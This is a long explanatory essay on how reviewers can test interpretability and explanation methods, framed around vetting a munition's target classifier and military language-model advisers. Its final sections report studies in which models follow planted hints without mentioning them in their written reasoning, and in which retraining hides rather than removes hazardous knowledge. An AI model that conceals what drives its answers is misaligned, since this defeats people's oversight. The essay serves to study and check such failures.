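In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to use sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in prompts that differed from the training examples. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are weighted sums of activations that engineers fit to labelled examples. The team decided to deprioritize basic research on sparse autoencoders.

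*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports much the same. Classifiers built on autoencoder features did worse, on average, than ordinary logistic regression in every setting tested. A reviewer worried about dirt tracks would want to spot spurious correlations in data, and the features looked promising for this, but simpler methods did about as well. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say promising results "initially tricked" them, and that the advantage disappeared each time they found a strong simple method to compare with. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also cites successful work in which Marks and colleagues used features to find and remove a bias in a classifier, but notes that the positive studies each examine a single example in detail.

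These results matter less for the terrain test than they seem to, because someone who already suspects terrain can fit a probe without an autoencoder, then use patching to test whether the classifier uses what the probe detects. The autoencoder was supposed to find shortcuts nobody suspected, and detection contests measure its ability to do that only indirectly.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a more troubling result from applying sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights. The usual automated scores, which measure how well a short description predicts when a feature is active, did not distinguish features found in these models from those found in trained ones. One likely reason is that a random network still passes along patterns in its input, so a feature that responds to one word can get an excellent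 score even if the network has not learned to do anything with that word. Similarly, a random image network might well produce a clear "dirt" feature, because dirt has a distinctive colour and texture. A manufacturer's catalogue of named features is therefore weak evidence until somebody has tested whether changing those features changes the label the network assigns.

Autoencoders also leave out information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually reduced a language model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Autoencoders may have improved since, but a reviewer can ask for the equivalent measurement on the munition. Suppose the classifier gives the same label with the reconstruction as without it for 960 of 1,000 vehicles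 (again invented). The named features then don't account for the other 40. At the developer's error rates, about 29 of 1,000 passing vehicles would be civilian vehicles wrongly marked for attack, and all 29 could be among those 40.

### The return to single neurons

During 2026 several researchers argued that using a second network had been unnecessary. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long essay published that October by the AI company Goodfire, made the boldest version of this argument. Its author, Nick Cammarata, had helped produce the early evidence for superposition from an image classifier called InceptionV1, and now thinks he and his colleagues misread it. A well-known neuron in that network responded to both cats and cars. According to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata found that it was detecting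 a V shape common to both.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary design improvements but the same training data and model size. In the new version, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. In a preliminary audit of a language model, Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of the units examined had one main function and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained, though Cammarata says these figures depend on what counts as one function.

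Other work supports parts of this. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates a language model's neurons and what those neurons add to its output. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) shows that many features of transcoders closely match single neurons. For these features, the neuron's activation predicted when the feature was active with a median score of at least 0.977, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the channel that carries information between a language model's layers but not in the neurons.

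The news report quotes two sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the top models. The number of neurons is also an obstacle. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models needed for each word or word fragment to predict nearly as well as they did with all of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. An engineer might understand each of those neurons and still be unable to follow what they do together.

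Neurons appeal to reviewers because they are part of the weapon's own model. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) points out that a neuron can be read without a separately trained tool, and that an engineer can remove it to test what it does. The paper also proposes that anyone who reports what a neuron responds to should specify the set of inputs, the unit of measurement, the resolution and the conditions under which the reading is valid. A reviewer could interpret the claim "Neuron 212 detects bare earth" much better with that information, especially if all the photographs came from one training ground.

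Two of the best-known teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., Google DeepMind, December 2025) announced a change from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, Anthropic, 2026) describes a similar shift towards work likely to help within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The shift means that fewer people are working on the kind of result that would let a reviewer rule out a hidden defect. Lindsey's stated reasons are mainly about urgency, so it does not show that complete understanding is impossible. Lindsey also mentions a growing need for forensic investigation after incidents, which resembles the task of explaining why a munition struck a farm truck.

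### From language models to seekers

Most of this work concerns language models, while many seekers, the parts of weapons that find and track targets, use vision networks. Patching and sparse autoencoders apply to any network whose activations an engineer can read and change. Some newer methods are harder to transfer to vision networks. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to describe activations in plain text and a second copy to rebuild the activations from the text. They used this method in auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An image classifier cannot produce text, so a copy of it could not write the descriptions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a "lens" that expresses a language model's intermediate concepts as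 words. Applied to the munition, the same technique could express concepts only as "military" or "civilian".

In other ways the munition's classifier should be easier to study. It gives one label per vehicle instead of a long text, and engineers can edit photographs to make matched pairs. It may also be small. The eight radar networks that Li and colleagues examined had at most 28 million learned numbers, whereas Qwen3-32B has about 32 billion.

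Cammarata's image work is probably the most relevant evidence, and it is encouraging about readability. Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly readable, but the smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one car neuron that covered many kinds of car. A classifier that has to run on a small aircraft's computer might likewise have a neuron that responds only to trucks but doesn't separate army trucks from farm trucks. The network would then have to tell them apart by something else, and the ground around them is an obvious candidate. An expert could at least discover this if the network were readable.

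Sparse autoencoders find background features in vision models. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a survey in which people and a language model explained two units that responded to "branches" and "water" in pictures. Most people recognised the branches, but some mentioned their texture, others their colour, and one person thought the unit might relate to the pictured bird's habitat or size. For "water", the suggestions included ripples and colour. An engineer could likewise find a "dirt track" unit in the munition without knowing whether it responds to ruts, the colour brown or the lack of road markings. Patching between photographs that differ in only one of these would help to show which.

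Work on small networks has had mixed results. *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness* describes using a sparse autoencoder to examine a network that had learned a simple task by trial and error. The autoencoder produced a number of readable features, but also many "dead" ones that never became active, so the method may need adapting.

Another option is to build the network so that fewer neurons are active. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a language model described what activated each of 100 sampled neurons in such a network, then used only that description to predict which of 20 new examples would activate the neuron. It was right 86.6 percent of the time, 43 percent better than for a conventional network with similar performance. That puts the conventional network at about 61 percent, not far above guessing. However, this was a language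 network, and none of these studies examined a targeting model. A state that wants comparable evidence for a seeker will have to pay for the experiments or make the manufacturer do so.

### Showing that no harmful mechanism exists

A reviewer would like the expert to certify that nothing in the classifier will make it mark farm trucks for attack. Finding and removing the terrain feature does not justify that certification, because the model may reach the same answer another way. In the patching example, the score fell only 40 percent of the way back.

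Lindsey and colleagues found a clear case of this in the model trained to score well with the flawed scoring program. It had learned to recommend chocolate in recipes, and when they asked it for the best ingredient in a soup, it answered "chocolate". Suppressing the features that represented the program's flaws changed the answer to "vegetables", even though the pathway through those features was weak. Several other pathways, which bypassed those features and started from general recipe features such as herbs, contributed more to the original answer, so the change did not prove that the suppressed features were its main cause. Even in the Dallas example, there was a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" alongside the route through "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel mechanisms for almost every prompt. Shone and Dunlap similarly report that making a model get a fact wrong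 usually required changing many neurons.

Failing to find a mechanism is also ambiguous. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming poems, Lindsey and colleagues found features for the planned rhyme word in about half of them. They could not tell whether the model hadn't planned ahead in the rest or their replacement model had no feature for the planned word. Similarly, an expert who finds no "olive paint" feature in the munition cannot tell whether its model doesn't represent olive paint or the method missed it.

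Retraining may make matters worse by hiding a flaw from tests. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined language models that others had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. If the manufacturer retrained the classifier to ignore dirt tracks, it might pass the terrain test but still contain the old connection, which could affect its output again on a kind of track that the retraining did not cover.

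To conclude that no harmful mechanism exists, a reviewer would need something like the following:

- The explained components, with everything else switched off or replaced by values from unrelated photographs, give the same labels as the full model, including the same mistakes.
- This holds for photographs from every setting in which commanders may use the weapon, and the engineers did not choose them because the analysis worked.
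- The engineers know what each component responds to at weak activations as well as strong ones, and have tested its effect on the label.
- They have also tested components in combination, since two harmless ones may do harm together and one may take over when another fails.

The last condition alone could be too hard to meet. A layer with 500 neurons has 124,750 pairs and more than 20 million groups of three. Engineers can use the weights to rule out many combinations whose neurons barely interact, but they would have to show that the ones they skipped do not matter. Even the redesigned InceptionV1 would probably fall short, since Cammarata claims only to "mostly understand" it.

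The reviewer needs much less to act on a harmful mechanism that the expert has found. If patching in the terrain feature made the model classify 150 of 200 farm trucks as targets (a hypothetical result), the reviewer could refuse to approve the munition for places with dirt tracks, even if no one understood the rest of the network. If the manufacturer then retrained the model and it passed the terrain test, the expert could report only that this particular mechanism seemed to be gone.

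## Checking that an explanation is true to the model

A report that the terrain mechanism seems to be gone is only as reliable as the method that produced it, and so is every heat map and concept score in a supplier's file. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what the model computes, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to a person, whether or not it is faithful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) credits this distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg, who argued that researchers often conflate the two.

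How plausible an explanation looks does not show whether it is faithful to the model. If the munition's classifier relies on dirt tracks, a faithful heat map will highlight the dirt and look wrong, while a map that neatly outlines the tank will look right and be false. Some developers train their models so that the heat falls on the right object. Akter et al. (2026) warn in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, a paper on medical scans, that a map's better overlap with a tumour does not by itself show that the model relies more on the tumour. The same limit applies if a weapons supplier reports that, say, 90 percent of the heat falls on the vehicle.

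These maps can only be checked indirectly, because there is no known correct answer to compare them with. Anyone who already knew what the model relied on would not need an explanation. It makes sense to start with the check that takes the least work, since a method that fails it needs no further testing.

### Randomising the weights

The engineers copy the munition's classifier and replace the copy's learned weights with random numbers, so that it can no longer recognise vehicles. They then use both versions to make heat maps of the same photographs. If the maps look alike, they cannot depend on anything the classifier learned.

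Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the weights of a large image network one block at a time, starting from the output. In a second version, they trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95 percent of them, then compared their maps with those from properly trained networks. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both versions. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in any picture without using a model. An outline of a tank looks like a good explanation of the label "tank", so a reviewer could easily accept such a map by eye.

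Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. A bird's shape was still visible in the maps after several blocks had been randomized, but the signs of the attributions, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the label, no longer matched the originals.

Later work disputed how much the test proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed on specially built pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, pointed out that a method scores better the less its two maps resemble each other, so one that produced random speckles would do extremely well.

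Binder and colleagues also showed that randomising some layers can leave much of a network working. Many networks have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its scores stayed closely related to the original scores, so a faithful map should also stay similar. In their deletion tests, guided backpropagation clearly did better than plain gradients. They conclude that the randomisation test can show whether a map responds to the weights, but cannot rank the methods that pass.

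A reviewer can use the randomisation test to rule out any saliency map that stays the same when the model is completely randomised, but passing the test is only weak evidence that a map is true to the model. A pass on one model also does not carry over to another, since *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that results for images do not transfer directly to text. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies the test to networks that both locate and name objects in an image, which is closer to a munition's task. The supplier should run the test on the munition's own classifier.

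### Deleting what the map highlights

If a heat map is faithful to the model, covering the parts it highlights should lower the model's score more than covering other parts. Suppose the engineers have a photograph that the model scores 0.95 for "military" (all numbers here are invented). They divide it into 100 squares and cover them with grey, ten at a time, starting with the squares the map highlights most. They then do this 50 times with the squares in random order and average the scores.

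| Squares covered | Score, hottest first | Score, random order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The usual summary is the average fall:

D = (1/L) Σ [F(x) − F(xₖ)]

Here xₖ is the photograph after round k of covering, and L is the number of rounds. The hottest-first order gives (0.35 + 0.55 + 0.70) / 3 = 0.53, and the random order gives (0.10 + 0.25 + 0.45) / 3 = 0.27. The squares the map marks as hottest matter more than most, but covering squares at random produces about half the same fall, so a supplier who reported only the 0.53 would exaggerate how well the map picks out the squares that matter.

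Covering random squares may be too easy a comparison. Hot squares usually lie next to each other, so covering them can hide a whole turret, while covering scattered squares leaves some of every part visible. The engineers should also cover a block of the same shape elsewhere in the picture and, separately, squares chosen by an edge detector.

The main objection is that a photograph covered in grey squares is unlike anything the model was trained on, so the model's score may fall because the picture is strange. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in everyday photographs with a constant colour, and a network's accuracy fell from about 77 percent to 0.5 percent. New networks trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.5 percent. The damaged pictures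 therefore still held most of the information the networks needed, and most of the original fall occurred because the first network had not been trained on such pictures.

Hooker and colleagues proposed deleting the highlighted pixels from every training and test picture, training a new network and measuring how much accuracy drops. On this test, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random. Two methods that combine many noisy versions of a map did far better.

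For a weapons review, this remedy has a serious drawback because the retrained network is not the one in the weapon. Suppose the munition's classifier relies on dirt and the heat map correctly shows this. If the engineers delete the dirt from every photograph and retrain, the new network can stay accurate by learning to recognise the vehicles instead, which would make the correct map appear wrong.

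Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found that a standard network often classified partly blacked-out photographs as "crossword puzzle" or "maze", apparently because of the pattern of black squares. They then compared four LIME maps: one from the network itself, one from a separately trained network of the same design, one from a different kind of network, and a random one. Deleting the top regions of each map changed the network's classifications about equally often, so on this network the test could not distinguish a real explanation from a random one.

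The test worked much better on a vision transformer. This type of network processes an image as a set of patches, so engineers can leave patches out instead of painting over them. The transformer's own map then did best, and the random map changed few answers. Training a standard network on pictures with half the patches missing also reduced the problem. A state could write either solution into the contract, provided it does so before the supplier trains the classifier.

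The choice of blank also affects which method scores best. Picard and colleagues proved this even for a model that is just a weighted sum. Integrated gradients and occlusion get the best possible deletion scores when the blank is zero, and plain gradients do when it is added random noise. A related test starts from the blank and adds pixels in order of their rated importance, highest first. It ranks methods more consistently, but 80 percent of its score comes from images far from anything in the training data. The reviewer should therefore choose the blank, because a supplier could pick the one that favours its own method.

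Even a good average score may be a poor guide to a single map. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), sponsored by the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence, tested deletion scores in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. They used one network, 10,000 small photographs and four explanation methods, and checked whether a score ranked the methods in the same order from one photograph to the next. Agreement never exceeded 0.48, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and researchers often regard anything below 0.65 as unreliable. Deleting the least important pixels first should have given the same ranking, but it reversed the order of the methods and put an edge detector among the best.

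Tomsett and colleagues stress that these figures describe one model and show only that such scores can be unreliable. That still matters to an investigator. If the munition strikes a farm truck, the investigator needs to know whether the map for that truck is faithful, and an average over thousands of other pictures can't show this.

Part of the inconsistency arises because "faithful" can mean several things. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One criterion is whether the score stays high when only the highlighted part of the input is kept. Another is whether the score falls when that part is removed.

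Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a photograph of a tank on dirt scores 0.95, and that one explanation highlights the turret while another highlights the dirt. The turret alone scores 0.70 and the dirt alone 0.40, so the turret explanation does better on the first criterion. Removing the turret lowers the score only to 0.90, because the model can still recognise the hull, but removing the dirt lowers it to 0.75, so the dirt explanation does better on the second criterion.

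Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither criterion is correct in itself, and that the choice between them has to be justified by the explanation's purpose. Their example is the notice US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to give the principal reasons. In a weapons review, the most relevant comparison is still between a farm truck on dirt and the same truck on paving, and neither criterion includes it.

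### Planting a shortcut

Engineers can test explanations on a model built with a known flaw. For the munition, they might add a small white mark to most of the military photographs in a copy of the training set and train a second classifier on that copy. They would then add the mark to 200 photographs of farm trucks. If the classifier's label changed to "military" for 180 of them (an invented figure), the engineers would know that it relies on the mark, and a faithful explanation of its output should reveal this.

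In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) took X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class of pictures. They counted a network as flawed if adding the planted signal to other pictures moved more than 85 percent of them into that class, and as clean if it moved fewer than 10 percent.

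When the tag was present, heat maps from both the flawed and the clean networks highlighted it fairly well. For the dog photographs, plain gradient maps scored 0.71 for the flawed network and 0.76 for the clean one on how closely they matched the tag's location, where 1 is a perfect match. The tag may have shown up in both because it has sharp edges. A reviewer who saw a bright tag in a heat map could therefore mistake a clean network for a flawed one.

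The results were worse when nobody suspected the shortcut. Someone who does not know about the tag may look only at pictures without it, where a map cannot highlight it. The attribution methods did not reliably reveal the blur even when the researchers knew about it. The concept test TCAV detected the tag and the stripes, with fewer false alarms, when the researchers tested for them. It missed the blur, and it did not indicate a problem when they tested only the ordinary medical concepts. In the same study, participants who had not been told about the shortcuts did not conclusively reject the flawed models, whichever explanation they saw.

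*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts, and offers a way to compare different types of explanation on this task. But both papers compare explanations from flawed and clean models, and a reviewer has no clean version of the munition's classifier to compare it with.

These results suggest a tougher version of the test. One team plants the shortcut, and a second team tries to find it with the supplier's explanation method, without being told what it is. The first team should include something without clear edges, such as a slight blur, because a camera slightly out of focus at the training ground could create such a shortcut by accident. The second team should also examine some clean models, so the reviewer learns how often the method raises a false alarm.

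Success would show that the method can find a strong, artificial shortcut in a similar model, but the real classifier might combine several weak clues, each much harder to detect than a mark that changes 90 percent of the labels.

### Comparing several methods

Data scientists often find that two methods explain the same output differently. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84 percent of participants said they had encountered this in their daily work.

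A simple way to measure disagreement between two methods is to count how many of their most important regions they share. If each picked ten of 100 squares at random, they would share one on average. In an invented example, integrated gradients and LIME share seven of their top ten squares on a photograph of a farm truck, and occlusion shares two with each. The reviewer should not settle the disagreement by majority. The methods may use different blanks, or occlusion may have missed redundant features. Engineers can look into both possibilities by editing the disputed squares and rerunning the classifier.

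Disagreement between explanation methods is useful mainly because it shows where to experiment. Agreement is weaker evidence, because similar methods tend to agree anyway and developers can produce agreement deliberately. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to adjust, during training, how much explanation methods disagree about the finished model. The technique is meant to spare users confusion, but a supplier who used it could no longer present the agreement as independent confirmation.

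Some disagreement is unavoidable when features occur together. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Turrets and caterpillar tracks, for example, nearly always appear together. Two training runs of the munition's classifier might produce equally accurate models, one relying on turrets and the other on tracks. A ranking that is faithful to each model will then change between them. Averaging over many models makes the ranking stable only by leaving the two features tied, which makes it incomplete.

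A retrained classifier therefore needs new explanations, even if its test scores are identical.

### Whether the supplier shaped the explanation

The previous checks mostly assume that the supplier is honest. But a supplier that wants to sell a weapon has a reason to prefer innocent explanations, and researchers have shown that a developer can shape a model so that common methods produce them. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues cited two papers on manipulating saliency maps. In 2019, Heo, Joo and Moon published work on manipulating the model itself, and in 2020, Slack and colleagues showed that LIME and SHAP (the standard software for Shapley values) are vulnerable too.

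A model can pass the randomisation and planted-shortcut tests and still have this problem, because those tests show whether a method works on other networks, not whether somebody has prepared this network for the method.

A developer can mislead reviewers without meaning to. One who trains a classifier until its heat maps fall on the vehicles may sincerely believe that it no longer relies on the ground. Someone can also get a reassuring explanation from an ordinary model by choosing the method, the blank and the photographs after seeing the results. Shanklin and colleagues cite legal research showing that this freedom lets providers select explanations that are hard to contest.

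The best protection is for the reviewer's own engineers to produce the explanations, using methods and photographs that the supplier did not know about when it trained the model. They should also confirm that the software in the delivered munitions is identical to the version they examined. Above all, they should test the classifier in realistic conditions. For example, if they fly the camera over a real farm truck parked on a dirt track and the classifier labels it "military", that result counts against the weapon even if the heat map appears to show no problem.

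### What attributions cannot establish

Reviewers use attributions to predict the model's behaviour. They expect a change in the dirt to change the score if the dirt's attribution is high, but not if it is close to zero. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for some of the most popular attribution methods this inference can be no better than guessing.

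The theorem covers methods that are both complete (their attributions add up to the total change in score) and linear, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values. If a model only adds up a separate function of each feature, a linear method gives each feature the attribution that its function would get alone.

A further assumption is that the model comes from a class flexible enough to behave in any specified way near the photograph and to follow a simple two-piece shape elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are this flexible. The other assumption is that the baseline extends beyond the small range of changes the reviewer is asking about, as a black image does.

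Now take two rival claims about a feature, such as "small changes to it have no effect" and "small changes to it raise the score". Any rule that chooses between them using only the attribution must satisfy:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance that the rule indicates an effect when there is one, and specificity is the chance that it indicates none when there is none, each for the model on which the rule performs worst. Even a coin toss reaches the limit, with 0.5 for both.

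The proof works because these attributions also depend on what the model does far from the photograph. Bilodeau and colleagues show that changing the model there can give the attribution any value without changing the model's behaviour near the photograph. Two models that behave in opposite ways near the photograph can therefore have the same attribution.

Integrated gradients can give a feature the same attribution in two models that respond differently when that feature changes. Suppose, as an invented example, that a vehicle's score depends only on the brightness of the ground, which is 0 in the baseline and 0.8 in the photograph. In model A, the score rises from 0.10 to 0.40 as brightness goes from 0 to 0.3, then stays level. In model B, it stays at 0.10 until brightness reaches 0.7, then rises to 0.40 at 0.8 and 0.70 at 0.9. Integrated gradients gives the ground an attribution of 0.30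 in both models. If the sun comes out and brightness rises to 0.9, model A still scores the vehicle 0.40, but model B scores it 0.70 and the munition treats it as a target.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not prove that the attributions for any particular network are useless. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They tested whether one could tell from the attributions if the output was sensitive to a feature, and if raising the feature would raise the output. Integrated gradients and Shapley values did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

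The image experiments used single pixels as features, while a weapons reviewer usually asks about whole regions, so regional attributions for the munition might be more informative. However, the theorem also extends to groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit, which applies even to very simple functions if some features are correlated, and finds that giving credit to groups of features can avoid it. That is a reason to treat a turret and its tracks as one item.

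Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times. In one of their examples, they test whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark. If there is a known limit on how sharply the model's output can change, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a response more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms. At 100 images a second, the test would take less than four minutes, and it would need only a sealed copy of the model. The number of runs needed grows very quickly with the number of features, so nobody could test every possible change to a photograph this way. Heat maps can still help engineers decide which changes to test.

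### The written reasoning of language models

Military staff now also get advice from language models, many of which write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is more plausible than a heat map because it is written in ordinary sentences. A model might write that a building is probably a headquarters because of its antennas and the vehicles outside, though the antennas may have had no effect on its answer.

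One common test adds a hint to the question and checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that Turpin and colleagues in 2023, and Chen and colleagues in 2025, found that models frequently followed such hints without mentioning them. A reviewer could adapt the test to a staff tool. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the tool assesses 100 buildings, then assesses them again with a note saying that a senior officer believes each one is a headquarters. If 40 answers change to agree with the officer and the reasoning mentions the note in only 14 of those cases, the other 26 explanations leave out what changed the answer.

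Another test uses pairs of questions that cannot both have the same answer. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether site A is closer to the hospital than site B, and yes again when asked whether B is closer than A, with a fluent argument each time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for such contradictions and finds that models trained to reason at length before answering are generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

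*Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two studies from 2025, by Emmons and colleagues and by Von Arx, which found that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. For example, a model that has to calculate a blast radius in several steps may depend on the numbers it writes down. But in 2026 Boppana and colleagues found that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, producing text that looks like reasoning but doesn't contribute to the answer. A staff officer cannot tell from the page which parts of the text the model used to reach its answer.

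Testers can check whether a step in a model's stated reasoning affects its answer by changing or removing the step and seeing whether the answer changes. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* notes that most research has judged whole responses rather than individual steps. This is a problem for military use, where a single sentence may matter most. If the reasoning includes "no civilians have entered since morning", the officer needs to know whether the model would have recommended the strike without it.

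If a tool displays only the model's answer, the officer could miss a factor that the reasoning mentioned. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines differences between the reasoning a model writes first and the answer it then gives. Keeping both would help an investigator, but some influences appear in neither, so the hint test would still be necessary. That test can detect only the influences that somebody thought to plant.

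## Checking that an explanation helps people find errors

An explanation can describe a model's computation accurately without helping its reader find the model's mistakes. The reader may misunderstand it, ignore it or merely feel reassured by it. To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers have to compare how well people perform with and without it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for many such experiments.

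### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

DARPA began planning its explainable AI programme in 2015, and the research ran from May 2017 to 2021. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes the aim as building systems that users could "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage". Appropriate trust meant relying on a system when it was right and doubting it when it was wrong, so an explanation that only raised people's confidence would not have met the aim.

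The programme had two challenge areas. In data analytics, software searched large collections of images, video and text for items of interest, such as two trucks being loaded, and an intelligence analyst had to decide which to report. In autonomy, a system learned to carry out simulated missions, and an operator had to decide which tasks to give it in future.

Eleven teams built explainable systems, five for analytics only, three for autonomy only and three for both. Some modified neural networks to learn features that are easier to explain. Others built models with a readable structure, or approximated an existing model from its behaviour, as LIME does. A separate group, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, starting with a survey of earlier research, *DARPA XAI Literature Review* (2019). The Naval Research Laboratory was the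 independent evaluator.

Gunning and Aha argued that nobody can score an explanation's effectiveness automatically, because it depends on how much the explanation helps a person. The evaluation plan therefore had people do the same task under four conditions: with full explanations, with partial explanations, with explanations switched off, and with an ordinary system that could not produce explanations. The measures were the quality of the explanation, task performance, and users' satisfaction, ability to predict the system's behaviour, and tendency to trust the system at the right times. Satisfaction is the least useful measure for a weapons reviewer, because users can be very satisfied with a false explanation.

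### What its managers reported

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies, according to its retrospective, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiment. The other 10,800 worked alone, for example through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

The managers counted the new explanation techniques, a public software toolkit and better-designed user studies among the successes. They had at first assumed that the most accurate models are the hardest to explain, but came to think that explainability can sometimes improve accuracy. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, who managed the second half of the programme, gives an example. A classifier that compared its evidence for each picture with the evidence it had used in training identified aircraft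 types correctly 88.9 percent of the time, up from 87.5 percent. The gain is small, but it counts against the idea that explanation always reduces accuracy.

DARPA asked the psychology group for a computational model of explanation, but the managers say this proved "a bridge too far", and the group produced descriptive models instead. The managers also dropped the plan to test every team on common problems, because a wider variety of problems seemed more valuable. The evaluator then developed a system for scoring the design of the user studies. This probably improved the experiments, but without common problems it is hard to say which team's explanations worked best. The retrospective concludes that no single kind of explanation suits everybody, and that the field still needs well-established measures of whether an explanation works.

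According to Turek, users prefer systems that explain their decisions, but explanations improve performance only if the task is hard enough for people to need the help, and the effort of interpreting them can make performance worse. Turek also reports that explanations help more when the AI is wrong. The slides give no figures for this, and experiments outside the programme have sometimes found the opposite.

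In one of Turek's examples, a team from Rutgers University and GE Healthcare explained the answers of a program that detects collapsed lungs. The team showed radiologists similar scans from the program's training data, and the radiologists could then predict the program's answer better than they could diagnose the condition. If both results come from the same scans, then on the scans that the program got wrong, the radiologists must have predicted its wrong answer more often than they gave the right one. They would then have learned something about how the program fails, which a reviewer also has to learn before setting conditions of use.

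*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models*, a team's account of its own work, reports that many agents that seemed to perform well were extremely brittle and did not lend themselves to explanation. Better explanations would not have fixed these problems.

### After-action review for AI

*From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes a series of experiments that a team at Oregon State University ran for the programme. In the first, 124 people watched an AI agent play a simple tank game and tried to predict its next move at 14 points. Some saw saliency maps, some saw bars showing the rewards the agent expected, some saw both and some saw neither. Only those who saw both described the agent's reasoning significantly better than those who saw neither. In all four groups, predictions were good in some situations and poor in others,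 and there was no evidence that anyone improved with practice.

The researchers came to think that people needed a procedure for using explanations as well as the explanations themselves. They adapted the after-action review, which the US Army has used for training exercises since the 1970s. In the AI version, a facilitator first explains the setting and the agent's objective. For each decision, the assessor compares what should have happened with what happened, writes down why, and records a lesson. At the end, the assessor draws general lessons from all the decisions.

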